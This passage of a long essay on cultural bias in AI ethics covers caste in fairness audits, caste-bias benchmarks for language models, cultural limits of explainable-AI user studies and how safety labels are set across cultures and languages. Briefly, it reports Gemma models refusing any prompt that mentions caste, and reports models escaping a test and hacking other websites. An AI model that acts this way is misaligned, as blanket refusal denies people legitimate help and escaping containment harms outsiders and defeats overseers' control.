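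An auditor who includes caste must still decide what to compare. One common measure, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups, and the bank fails it badly. Another, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Suppose that 350 of the dominant-caste applicants and 150 of the others would repay, perhaps because discrimination has left the second group with lower and less steady incomes. If the bank approves exactly those 500 people, it satisfies equal opportunity because it has predicted repayment perfectly, but its lending still carries forward the effects of past discrimination.

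### What 36 experts said about fairness in India

Sambasivan and four colleagues at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, each with 10 to 30 years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They also studied news reports, policy documents and existing uses of AI in India. They concluded that a standard fairness test depends on things India often lacks, starting with reliable data.

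Fairness tests usually assume that each record describes the person named in it. One interviewee found that women borrowed in the names of male relatives, and repaid the loans themselves, because they expected credit-scoring systems to be biased against women. The lender's records would then show men repaying reliably and few women borrowing. Women also often borrowed phones, and male heads of household answered surveys on their behalf. So the zero gender gap in the loan example would be hard to trust if it came from real data.

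Other people are missing from the data altogether. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time. An audit of approval rates covers only people who managed to apply, which is one reason some of the experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed counted access as part of fairness. The data that does exist can reflect the views of those who are online. Many of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed worried that middle-class users of safety apps were marking Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as dangerous, which could lead to heavier policing there.

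The second problem was recourse, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Interviewees said automation often removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to help with mistakes. One described communities that don't know "who to go to to fix the problem" when their welfare payments stop. Even when users could report a problem, companies sometimes recognised it only after an activist contacted their staff directly.

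Interviewees also thought that officials and journalists expected too much of AI and questioned it too little. Delhi's police used face recognition to help identify protesters in 2020, although the system was reportedly so inaccurate that it could not tell boys from girls. An official statement defended it with the words "This is a software. It does not see faith." But police records are skewed by caste and religion. Dalits and Adivasis made up 34% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015 but about 25% of the population, so a system that searches such records may well affect them more.

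Sambasivan and colleagues therefore want changes that go well beyond adding caste to a list of groups. They want researchers to distrust Indian datasets until someone has checked them, to work with the people who collect data locally, and to let marginalised communities say what they consider fair. They also call for systems that work on cheap phones with poor connections, and for partnerships with journalists and campaigners who might expose failures.

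The interviews are good evidence that these failures can happen, but not of how often they do. The researchers interviewed experts who already worked on injustice, not ordinary users. They also acknowledge that several of the problems are not particular to India. People in many countries share phones, and few customers anywhere find it easy to appeal against an automated decision.

The calculations in standard fairness tests work the same way when "race" is replaced with "caste", and researchers have since done roughly this with language models. A defender of the tests could therefore argue that the method is sound and only its default groups are parochial. But the substitution is less useful to a bank that has no reliable record of its applicants' castes or sexes.

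### Caste bias in language models

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 105 fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had to complete each sentence, such as a description of a sewage cleaner, with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", the highest-ranked caste group. It chose the stereotyped answer 80 times (76%), compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 almost never refused to complete a sentence, whereas the older GPT-4o had refused 42% of them.

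Refusing makes sense when a question has no good answer, but models can refuse too often. *IndiCASA* (2025), a test of small models, found that Google's Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion at all. A model that refuses such prompts cannot help a Dalit employee who wants to know how to report harassment.

A model can also avoid stereotypes when a prompt names a group but fall back on them when the prompt only hints at it. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) hints at groups through habits and possessions, such as wearing a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. Each question describes two people this way and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. For example,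 a model that gave 70 stereotyped answers, 10 that went the other way and 20 of "unknown" would score 0.60.

That was the average caste score for the eight models with downloadable weights. The same models averaged 0.43 on social class, 0.30 on age and 0.11 on religion, and several were close to zero on gender, the most studied of these. Two of the three closed models did much better on caste: Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. Giving the open models a fairness instruction and five examples of good answers cut their average caste score only to 0.23, while their scores for gender, region, religion and class fell to 0.04 or less.

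This fits the complaint that developers have focused on the groups American researchers care about. But the ranking is less reliable than the individual scores. The caste questions came from a separate Indian collection, which may contain stronger stereotypes than the others, and only ten people in India checked the caste hints.

### From stereotypes to salaries and jobs

A model that gives stereotyped answers may still treat people equally when it advises them or assesses their applications. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested advice more directly, with 39,150 prompts in which an Indian technology worker asks for a figure, such as a likely salary or a price to charge. The researchers kept the worker's qualifications the same and changed one detail of identity, chosen from 87 that included 24 caste labels. They wrote every prompt in both English and Hinglish, a mixture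 of Hindi and English.

For two otherwise identical prompts with answers *a* and *b*, they measured the gap as:

$$\Delta\% = \frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2} \times 100$$

If a model suggests ₹900,000 to one worker and ₹1,100,000 to the other, the gap is 20%. The gap averaged 20.2% across nine models, from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. These figures combine caste with religion, region, gender, disability and location, and most models had their largest gaps between urban and rural workers.

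The formula also does not account for which worker gets more. A model whose answers vary erratically with wording would have a large average gap even if no caste consistently got less. Nair and colleagues measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 had a fairly small average gap of 12.0% but the most consistent ranking, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. Sarvam and DeepSeek V3.2 had much larger gaps and the least consistent rankings. A small gap that always favours the same groups could easily do more harm over a career than a large one that changes direction.

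Marriage is a harder case because caste does affect how Indian families judge a match. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 real profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, combining five caste groups with five income levels. Five models rated the profiles out of ten from the point of view of a prospective bride or groom. Average ratings were up to about 30% higher for matches within a caste than for matches across castes. With GPT-5-nano as a prospective groom, each step of distance in the caste ranking reduced a bride's rating for social acceptance by about one point. Being in the lowest income bracket instead of the highest reduced it by only about a quarter of a point.

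The prompt told the model that the person "comes from a traditional family". A 2012 survey found that only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a low rating for social acceptance may accurately predict the family's reaction, and an honest adviser might give the same warning. A matrimonial site that used such ratings to decide which profiles people see would be much worse, because it would hide Dalit men from women who might have liked them.

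The newest test of hiring, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), found no overall caste bias. The study put 80 names on each of a set of résumés for 14 kinds of job in India and had four open models score them. Surnames associated with Scheduled Castes or Tribes made no statistically significant difference to the scores or the chance of being shortlisted. By contrast, *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, according to Roy and colleagues' summary.

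The surnames may explain part of the newer result. Roy and colleagues count Yadav among the names associated with reserved groups, but most people with that name are listed by the government as Other Backward Classes. If the models didn't associate some of the names with Dalits, the comparison would understate any bias against Dalits.

Individual scores also varied widely. One model gave each of two versions of an IT worker's résumé 85 out of 100. After the researchers removed two qualifications from both, "Pooja Nadar" scored 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" scored 78. In another case, the name from the reserved group scored 23 points higher. Such differences can cancel out across a caste and still keep a particular applicant from getting a job for no good reason.

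Together, the tests give strong evidence that many models have learned caste stereotypes, but mixed evidence that these stereotypes affect decisions about jobs and pay. Each test covered particular versions of models, which companies often replace within months.

### Dominance inside India

Privileged castes within India, as well as the West, can dominate AI ethics. Nearly all of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that the people who build AI for India, including Indians, were remote from the communities it affects. Several described Indian AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes. One asked, "Then it becomes fairness for who?" All five researchers said that they too were privileged by class, caste or both. Reviews that count guidelines by country miss these differences because they count a guideline as Indian whatever the caste or class of the people who wrote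 it.

Correcting an AI system for Western bias can introduce a bias from within India. A face recognition service used by police in eight Indian states was based on a Western model, so its makers retrained it on photographs of Indian film stars. These stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and don't look like most Indians, so the retraining may have done little for darker-skinned people.

The two Indian language models in these tests did no better than foreign ones. BharatGPT, adapted for Indian languages and culture, rated Dalit marriage candidates lower, as the foreign models did. Sarvam had the largest gaps in salary and price advice, but its inconsistent rankings may reflect general unreliability more than a dominant caste's outlook, and BharatGPT is a very small model. These results are a good reason not to assume that local development removes caste bias, but they are weak evidence that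 it makes the bias worse.

### Reservations and equal treatment

Nearly all of the interviewees brought up India's reservation system as a possible approach to fairness in AI. The system sets aside places in public universities, government jobs and legislatures for disadvantaged groups. Equal treatment usually means applying the same rule to everyone regardless of caste, but reservations are based on the view that this produces unjust results when one group has faced centuries of exclusion.

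The loan example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the bank can afford 500 loans and reserves half of them for the oppressed caste. It now approves 250 people from each group, so the 40-point gap disappears. But only 150 of the oppressed-caste applicants would repay, so 100 loans go to people who won't, and the bank must reject 100 dominant-caste applicants who would have repaid. Equal opportunity was fully met before, but there is now a 29-point gap against the dominant caste, because the bank approves 250 of the 350 dominant-caste applicants who would repay and all 150 of the oppressed-caste applicants who would.

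Quotas are poorly suited to lending, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too. The case for them is stronger in university admissions, since a student with lower marks from a worse school may do well once admitted. Sambasivan and colleagues cite several studies in which reservations redistributed resources to oppressed groups.

India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste but allows it to make special provision for disadvantaged castes, and the Indian Supreme Court has treated reservations as a way of achieving equality. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has rejected racial quotas in university admissions. An auditor who applied an American test of equal treatment to an Indian public university could therefore report as discrimination a policy that Indian law permits and often requires. This is probably the clearest case of content bias in fairness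 testing, because the two legal systems allow different remedies even for the same injustice.

Reservations still leave the problem of choosing groups. Some Dalit castes are better off than others and can take most of the reserved places, which is why the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that states may divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups. Quotas also don't usually apply to private companies, which can use AI in hiring or lending without following them.

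### The risks of recording caste

An auditor can't measure whether an AI system's performance differs by caste without knowing people's castes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that there is no published performance data broken down by caste for any AI system in use in India, and warns that collecting such data would create a risk of misuse. An employer could use the records to discriminate, and a leak could expose people who hide their caste to rent a flat.

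The records might also be poor. India's next census will let people state their caste in their own words. In *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, the journalist Nair (2026) reported a warning that this could make the results unusable, partly because officials have no legal power to merge different entries afterwards.

Tests with invented people, such as those on salaries and résumés, avoid the danger because they don't need anyone's real caste, but they can't show what happened to a bank's actual applicants. An auditor could guess caste from surnames, but would get many people wrong and would be labelling people without their consent. It might be safer for an independent body to ask applicants their caste directly, keep the answers, and give the bank only the totals.

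Public universities and government employers could start sooner, since they already hold caste certificates for people who claimed reserved places. But those people submitted their certificates to get a place and may not want them used for anything else. The bank in the loan example has no certificates, so its auditor would have to rely on applicants to volunteer their caste. The applicants most likely to refuse may well be the ones the audit is meant to protect.

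## Transparency and explicability: who AI explanations are tested on

An audit can show that a bank's AI system turns down one group more often than another, but it won't tell a rejected applicant why. Most guidelines deal with that question under transparency or explicability. Ahn et al. (2025), who study how people judge AI explanations, use the example of Peter, who is refused a loan after an AI-based screening. The bank could respond in at least four ways:

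- Disclosure: the bank tells Peter that an AI system assessed the application, and what data it used.
- A technical explanation: the bank describes how the system reached its result, for example by listing how much Peter's income, debts and past payments each counted.
- An explanation Peter can act on: the bank says what would have changed the result, such as paying off £2,000 of debt. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.
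- An answerable person: a named member of staff reviews the decision and can reverse it.

The bank can do any of these without the others. Peter could receive a full list of the factors and have nobody to complain to, or meet a helpful manager who does not know how the system works.

Transparency was the most common principle in Jobin and colleagues' sample of guidelines, but guidelines use the word for different things. PwC's guide mostly promises technical explanations, while Tencent's framework promises audits and a right to know. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and separately gives them a right to an explanation of some important decisions.

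Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, stresses that computer scientists, legal scholars and legislators also approach explainability differently from one another. In 2025 the EU's highest court considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Langenbucher therefore thinks counterfactual explanations of this kind could be useful.

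### Internal and external reasons

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems' results understandable to people. Some systems, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For more complex ones, developers usually add a method that identifies afterwards which factors led to a result and presents them as a picture, a set of scores or a sentence. Atf and Lewis warn that such an explanation may not reflect the system's actual computations, even when the two agree on the result.

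In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) argue that the most popular AI explanations probably suit Western users best. They draw on psychological studies of how people explain one another's behaviour. Participants in individualist cultures such as the United States tended to give what Peters and Carman call internalist explanations, which cite a person's attitudes, character or beliefs. Participants in collectivist cultures, including India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China, more often gave externalist explanations, which cite social norms, the difficulty of a task or economic circumstances. For example, an internalist explanation of why a nurse helps a patient is that she wants to help, while an externalist one is that it is her job.

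Most AI explanations for ordinary users are internalist in Peters and Carman's sense, because they cite the system's inner workings, often in words that suggest a mind. In one of their examples, Wiski, a learning app that recommends exercises, told students, "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their externalist alternative is, "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!" In a medical example from AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), the externalist version cites the diagnostic criteria to explain a flu diagnosis, much as a driver might cite the rules of the road to explain stopping at a red light.

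Peters and Carman infer that many people in collectivist cultures, which by one estimate make up 70% of the world's population, may find internalist explanations unsatisfying and trust them less. They list other differences that might matter. In one study, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of ambiguous situations than Americans did. Some cultures have no close equivalent of "think" or "belief", and in parts of the Pacific people are expected not to speculate publicly about what others are thinking. "Wiski thinks" might sound odd there, or even rude.

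The argument depends on an analogy between people and machines, because the psychologists asked about human behaviour. Someone who explains a nurse's actions by her job may explain a computer's output differently. The analogy is presumably stronger for users who see AI as humanlike, but the evidence on who does so is mixed. Peters and Carman cite a study in which participants from WEIRD countries emphasised a virtual agent's human qualities and others emphasised its artificiality. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), by contrast, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated a chatbot as more humanlike (3.98 on average) than those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Japan and South Korea usually count as collectivist, but here they resembled the United States and Germany.

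The line between internal and external reasons is also less clear for a machine than for a nurse. Peters and Carman count a list of the factors that most influenced a system's decision as internalist, but in Peter's case those factors would be income and debts, which are economic circumstances. The two Wiski sentences also differ in several ways, so a student who preferred the second might dislike the idea of an app thinking, or might like being compared with other students.

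### What 206 user studies tested

Peters and Carman also checked whom researchers had tested explanations on. In July 2022 they searched three databases for studies since 2012 in which more than five people responded to explanations of AI decisions. They found 206, of which 183 focused on internalist explanations. Only seven covered external factors such as social rules or functions. In 193 of the studies (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond.

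Nearly half of the studies (99) did not report which country or region their participants came from. Of the other 107, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD participants. The United States appeared in 53 studies, China in five and India in four.

Because of the missing information, the share across all 206 studies could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the 99 samples was entirely WEIRD, to 90%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably closer to the top of that range, since 60 of the 206 studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where about 80% of workers are American.

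Researchers also generalised beyond the people they had tested in 75 of the 107 studies (70.1%). One concluded that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". The habit was not confined to studies of Western participants:

| Participants | Studies | Generalised beyond them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 | 72% |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 | 56% |

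The last two groups are too small for the differences to mean much. Researchers seem to write about "users" in general wherever their participants live, and this practice favours Western users mainly because most participants are Western.

The 70.1% figure partly reflects grammar. Peters and Carman counted a paper if its main claims included even one general statement, and one of their suggested corrections only changes "users are more interested in solutions" to "users were". Some researchers may have used the present tense out of habit. Peters and Carman accept that a broad conclusion can be justified, but argue that researchers who had considered whether their findings applied elsewhere should have said so, and very few did.

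Peters and Carman examined 34 literature reviews of these user studies and found that 28 did not mention relevant cultural differences and 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling. Only one review warned against overgeneralising, and it also overgeneralised some results.

This is strong evidence of authorship bias in the supply of data, but much weaker evidence of effect bias, because none of the 206 studies compared how people respond to internalist and externalist explanations. An explanation tested only in Ohio might work just as well in Lagos. Peters and Carman acknowledge this gap and say only that the earlier psychology research gives reason to expect a difference.

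Researchers still report little about their participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that 56 gave participants' gender, 42 their age range and 34 their knowledge of AI. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the participants were computer science students or the people who will use the system.

Many explanation methods have never been tested on users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm that only 128 (0.7%) had tested explanations on people. That percentage must be too low, since Peters and Carman had found 206 such studies by mid-2022. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed papers that described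 their tests in other words. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which involved actual users. Even if that figure is typical, most methods have not been shown to help anyone, in the West or elsewhere.

### Comparing explanations across cultures

A direct test of the argument would give the same explanations to people from different cultures and see whether the explanations help some more than others. It isn't enough to show that one group trusts AI more. Suppose that an explanation raises average trust from 50 to 55 points in Germany and from 60 to 65 in South Korea. Koreans trust the system more throughout, but the explanation works equally well in both countries. The relevant number is the difference between the two gains:

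$$D = (K_{\text{with}} - K_{\text{without}}) - (G_{\text{with}} - G_{\text{without}})$$

K and G are average trust in South Korea and Germany, with and without the explanation. D is zero in this example, so there is no sign that the explanation suits one country better.

In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu compared these two countries in a study of 297 participants using ExplainitAI, a chatbot built on GPT-4. They varied the topic and one feature of the explanations, which they call "contextual information". Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, had a better experience with it and were more likely to see AI as an opportunity. People trusted it less on disputed subjects such as migration than on health or entertainment.

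The Koreans' higher trust resembles the gap between 50 and 60 in the example, so it provides little information about explanations. The interaction between country, topic and explanation is more relevant, because it suggests that no single style of explanation is best for everyone in a country on every subject. But contextual information differs from an externalist explanation, and having only about 150 people per country makes it hard to estimate precisely how the three factors combine.

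*Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers’ Trust* (Robert, Du and Yang, 2022) used an online video survey of 118 people to study automated cars. Participants saw a car act with no explanation, with an explanation before or after it acted, or with an explanation followed by a request for permission. It compared people from lower-context cultures, where communication is mostly explicit, with people from higher-context cultures, where more is left implied.

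Culture affected trust only when the car gave explanations, which is the kind of difference D measures. But people from higher-context cultures, which are commonly associated with East Asia, trusted the car more, especially when it asked permission. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if explanations served non-Western users badly. The study doesn't refute Peters and Carman, though, because it varied when drivers received an explanation and whether they could object, not whether the reasons were internal or external.

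*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) compared people by thinking style instead of by country. Analytic thinkers tend to focus on an object and its category, while holistic thinkers tend to focus on its context. The study found that holistic thinkers preferred explanations that cited an AI agent's goals, and analytic thinkers preferred ones that cited its beliefs. For example, a cooking robot might say that it is heating a pan because it wants to make pancakes, or because it believes the batter is ready.

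This may be weaker support for the cultural argument than it seems, even though psychologists have often found more holistic thinking in East Asia. Goals and beliefs are both internal states, so Peters and Carman would class both explanations as internalist. Some users who dislike one internalist explanation may just want a different one. Preferences were also affected by gender, education, religious beliefs and party affiliation, which vary within any country.

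Evidence from outside explainable AI suggests that a poor cultural fit can be hard to notice. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports a study in which Japanese and American participants received drafts in a high-context or a low-context style. The Japanese participants kept more of the text in the high-context drafts, which fitted their culture, than in the low-context ones (reliance scores of 0.904 and 0.869), but they kept most of the text in both. The Americans showed no significant difference. If people treat explanations similarly, a company could not conclude from steady use that its explanations suited everyone.

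Direct comparisons are still rare. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that cross-cultural studies of people's preferences about AI in general "remain scarce". The Worldwide Universities Network's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026) announces a larger experiment. Participants in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America will ask for advice on health, education and mental health, using either ordinary ChatGPT or a version that explains its answers. The experiment could show whether explanations affect trust differently across regions, but it may not settle whether externalist reasons would work better, because the planned explanations describe how confident the system is and why it gave an answer.

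Little evidence suggests that people outside the West care less about transparency itself. In Carroll and colleagues' choice experiment, transparency ranked at least as high among the principles for Chinese participants as for German ones, so the result does not justify offering Chinese users fewer explanations.

### Testing explanations on more people

Peters and Carman recommend that researchers recruit more widely, for example through Prolific or LabintheWild, a website designed to reach more varied participants. They add that this would also benefit companies whose customers are mainly in rich countries, because many of those customers have family backgrounds elsewhere. But recruiting in several countries doesn't guarantee much variety. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* found similarly high expectations of transparency among heart patients in Germany,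 the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which are all Western countries.

Online recruitment also misses people without internet access. One of Oguine and colleagues' experts described farmers who wanted to know how an AI tool could predict rain. These farmers might never see a survey on Prolific. Researchers would have to visit them, probably with someone who speaks their language, which costs far more than an online survey.

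An easier step is to state whom a result covers. Peters and Carman want researchers to describe their participants' cultural backgrounds or explain why they expect a finding to apply to other people. They also suggest writing "US users" or "our participants" instead of "users". This wouldn't improve the explanations, but a developer in Jakarta would know that the study hadn't tested them there.

Peters and Carman used country or region as a stand-in for culture because most studies reported nothing else. They suggest that future researchers ask each participant about nationality, ethnicity, country of residence and home language, and include questions on individualism from an established survey. Researchers could then use regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to see which best predicts people's responses. If home language mattered more than nationality,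 for instance, a developer might do better to improve translations than to design a different explanation for each country.

Even a very diverse sample would not test the main argument unless researchers also varied the explanations. They could write an internalist and an externalist version of each explanation, with the same facts and about the same length, and show both to people in several countries. Besides asking which version people prefer, they should test whether each one helps someone in Peter's position spot a mistake in the decision or work out what to change, because an appealing explanation can still be misleading.

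Externalist explanations might fail that test if they only appeal to authority. Telling Peter that "the bank's rules require this" would help him very little. But "the bank's managers decided to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income" identifies a choice that people made and can be asked to defend. Peter has reason to want that information whether he lives in Manchester or Seoul, and a list of the system's internal factors leaves it out.

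## Non-maleficence: whose judgement of harm AI safety rules follow

Almost everyone agrees that AI systems should not cause harm, but a chatbot can't follow that principle until somebody decides what counts as harm. Companies usually do this in four steps. First, staff write a list of harm categories, such as hate speech or dangerous advice. People called labellers or raters then read examples and mark the harmful ones. Engineers use those labels to train the chatbot, or a separate filter that blocks its worst answers. Finally, they test the result on new examples, which also need labels.

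One culture's judgement of harm can affect which harms are on the list, who does the labelling, how engineers combine conflicting labels, and which languages the tests cover.

### Writing the categories

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one such list in unusual detail. Raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered questions in five categories: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations.

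Harmful content meant anything that could directly lead to serious and immediate harm to people or animals, which anyone would probably consider harmful. Other categories are more open to dispute. A chatbot could fail on political affiliation by "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic", but people in Texas and Tehran would disagree about which topics are controversial. It could commit a policy violation by promoting a brand or a celebrity, which seems to be more of a concern for the company than for its users.

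If a rater answered yes to any of 16 questions, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Under this strict rule, raters with a 3% chance of wrongly saying yes to each question would mark about 39% of harmless conversations as unsafe, if their mistakes were independent.

The rule also creates a problem for anyone who wants the list to reflect more cultures, because adding a question can make more conversations count as unsafe but never fewer. A list that combined every society's worries could therefore block much that most of those societies accept.

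### Counting the votes

Suppose a company asks 100 labellers to judge a comment and blocks it if at least half find it harmful. Eighty labellers are from country A, where 20% find the comment harmful, and 20 are from country B, where 90% do. In total, 34 labellers (16 from A and 18 from B) find it harmful, so the company allows it. If the company gave the two countries equal weight instead, the result would be the average of 20% and 90%, or 55%, and it would block the comment.

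More generally, if *w* is the weight given to country B, the score is:

$$S = 0.9w + 0.2(1-w)$$

The comment fails once *w* reaches about 43%. Nobody's opinion has to change for the verdict to change. The company could also let each country decide for itself, or block a comment everywhere if a majority in either country objects:

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per labeller (34%) | Allowed | Allowed |
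| Equal weight for each country (55%) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Each country decides for itself | Allowed | Blocked |
| Either country can block it everywhere | Blocked | Blocked |

None of these rules for combining labellers' judgements is neutral. Counting each labeller once gives country A's 80 labellers more influence than country B's 20, though the company may have hired more people in A only because they were cheap or easy to recruit. Weighting the countries equally makes each labeller in B count as much as four in A, and if the company applied this rule worldwide, Iceland would have as much say as India. Deciding separately for each country respects both majorities, but it doesn't help people in B if the comment is about them and spreads in A. Some companies have begun to consult the public about the rules, which raises the same question of how to weight the answers.

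Companies may not notice the disagreement. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If the company picked three people at random from the 100 in this example, there would be about a 51% chance that none came from country B.

### How much labellers disagree

Aroyo and colleagues avoided this problem by having every rater judge every conversation. For the part of the dataset they analysed most closely, 104 people in the United States each rated 350 conversations. The company's safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters in 34% of cases. Only the experts judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority of raters did in 4%.

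A filter trained on the experts' labels would therefore block much of what most of these raters thought acceptable. The experts may have been right, since their job is to notice dangers others miss. But companies often check raters against expert labels, and a rater who always sided with the majority in this study would have looked wrong a third of the time. The figure would probably be lower for everyday conversations, because the researchers chose conversations in which people were trying to cause trouble.

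These disagreements were all within one country. Aroyo and colleagues also had people in India and the United States rate another 990 conversations, but their paper concentrates on the American set.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to each rate 40 social media comments for offensiveness. The regions often disagreed, but the split was not between Western and non-Western regions. Majorities in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian samples found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the Indian, East Asian, sub-Saharan African and Western European samples did not. North America also agreed with the Arab region, and Western Europe with sub-Saharan Africa, about a comment on same-sex marriage and God's law.

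Some of these splits may be due to chance, because a region's verdict on a comment could depend on as few as three people. Suppose that 40% of people in every region find a comment offensive. The chance that at least two out of three raters find it offensive is about 35%, so we would expect a majority of raters to call it offensive in roughly three of the eight regions, even though opinion is identical everywhere. Half of the comments were ones that earlier raters had tended to disagree about, which makes chance splits more likely.

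It is safer to use the data to compare how much people agree within and across regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in one region and those elsewhere. In six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders, so region matters, but agreement was low even within regions. When Davani and colleagues grouped people by their moral values instead, agreement in one group reached 0.18, higher than in any region, though some other groups agreed less than most regions did.

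Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religious, sexual or gender groups. A filter's mistakes are also likely to matter most for these comments, because online abuse often targets such groups.

All the comments were in English, and all the participants said they were fluent in it. But people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. Americans seem unlikely to have found the English harder, so some participants elsewhere may have guessed instead of admitting they were unsure. Someone who misses an insult may well rate it as harmless.

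### Safety outside English

More recent criticism focuses more on whether safety measures work in people's own languages than on what offends them. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article on the news site Rest of World, gives examples from Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In statements to patients about their treatment, it turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

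The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) had used the same examples in its *Preliminary Report* in July, taking them from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025). That study found that errors were most common with medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language and differences in word order. Nigatu and colleagues also tested changes made before translation, but these did not reduce the risk to patients if the underlying system translated badly.

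Figurative language can hide an emergency. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports a case in which "waters have broken" became "thrown away water". A health chatbot given the second phrase might not detect that a woman was in labour.

These failures are serious, but they aren't evidence of different ideas about harm. A doctor in Asmara and a doctor in London would both be horrified by the insecticide sentence. This is effect bias without content bias, so the remedy is better data and more testing in Tigrinya, without redefining harm. But choosing which languages to test still means judging whose safety comes first.

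*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) reports that developers in the Global South often have to use models whose safety filters were designed in English and checked on widely used languages, while their users may write in less common languages or switch between Hindi and English in one sentence. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026) reports that safeguards against harmful requests may work less well outside English. The *Preliminary Report* cites recent studies that found that the general performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing.

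Some researchers are trying to change the categories of harm as well as the languages. *AI Safety Tools Fall Short for African Languages* (ovr.news, 2026) reports that the team behind a test called UbuntuGuard used input from 155 experts to write safety policies suited to African languages and local conditions. Those policies could show whether African experts would add harms that companies have left out or mostly want existing rules to work in more languages.

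### Dangerous models and ordinary harms

Liz Orembo, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, thinks the most important omission is deployment risks, which depend on where and how an institution uses a system. For example, a credit-scoring system may exclude informal workers, or an automated welfare system may give people no way to appeal. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes deployment risks from model risks, which come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone build a biological weapon.

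A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still cause harm in a country with weak courts and no effective data regulator. Orembo argues that current safety rules are written as if every country had strong institutions. A transparency report, for instance, achieves little if no journalist or regulator can act on it. Orembo wants African countries to pool their experts in a regional safety institute, because few of them could afford a sophisticated one alone.

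Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, also argue that lists of AI risks look objective but depend on what people choose to name and measure. That is true, but a choice made in California can still be a good one. An engineered pandemic would kill people in Nairobi too, and poorer health systems would probably cope worse. Risks from AI models are also no longer just speculation. Chandran reports that OpenAI paused training a model weeks after its models had escaped from a test and hacked other websites. Orembo accepts that these concerns are legitimate. The disagreement is mostly about where money and attention should go, and it would be a mistake to settle it by treating bioweapons as a Western preoccupation.

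### Missed harms and blocked help

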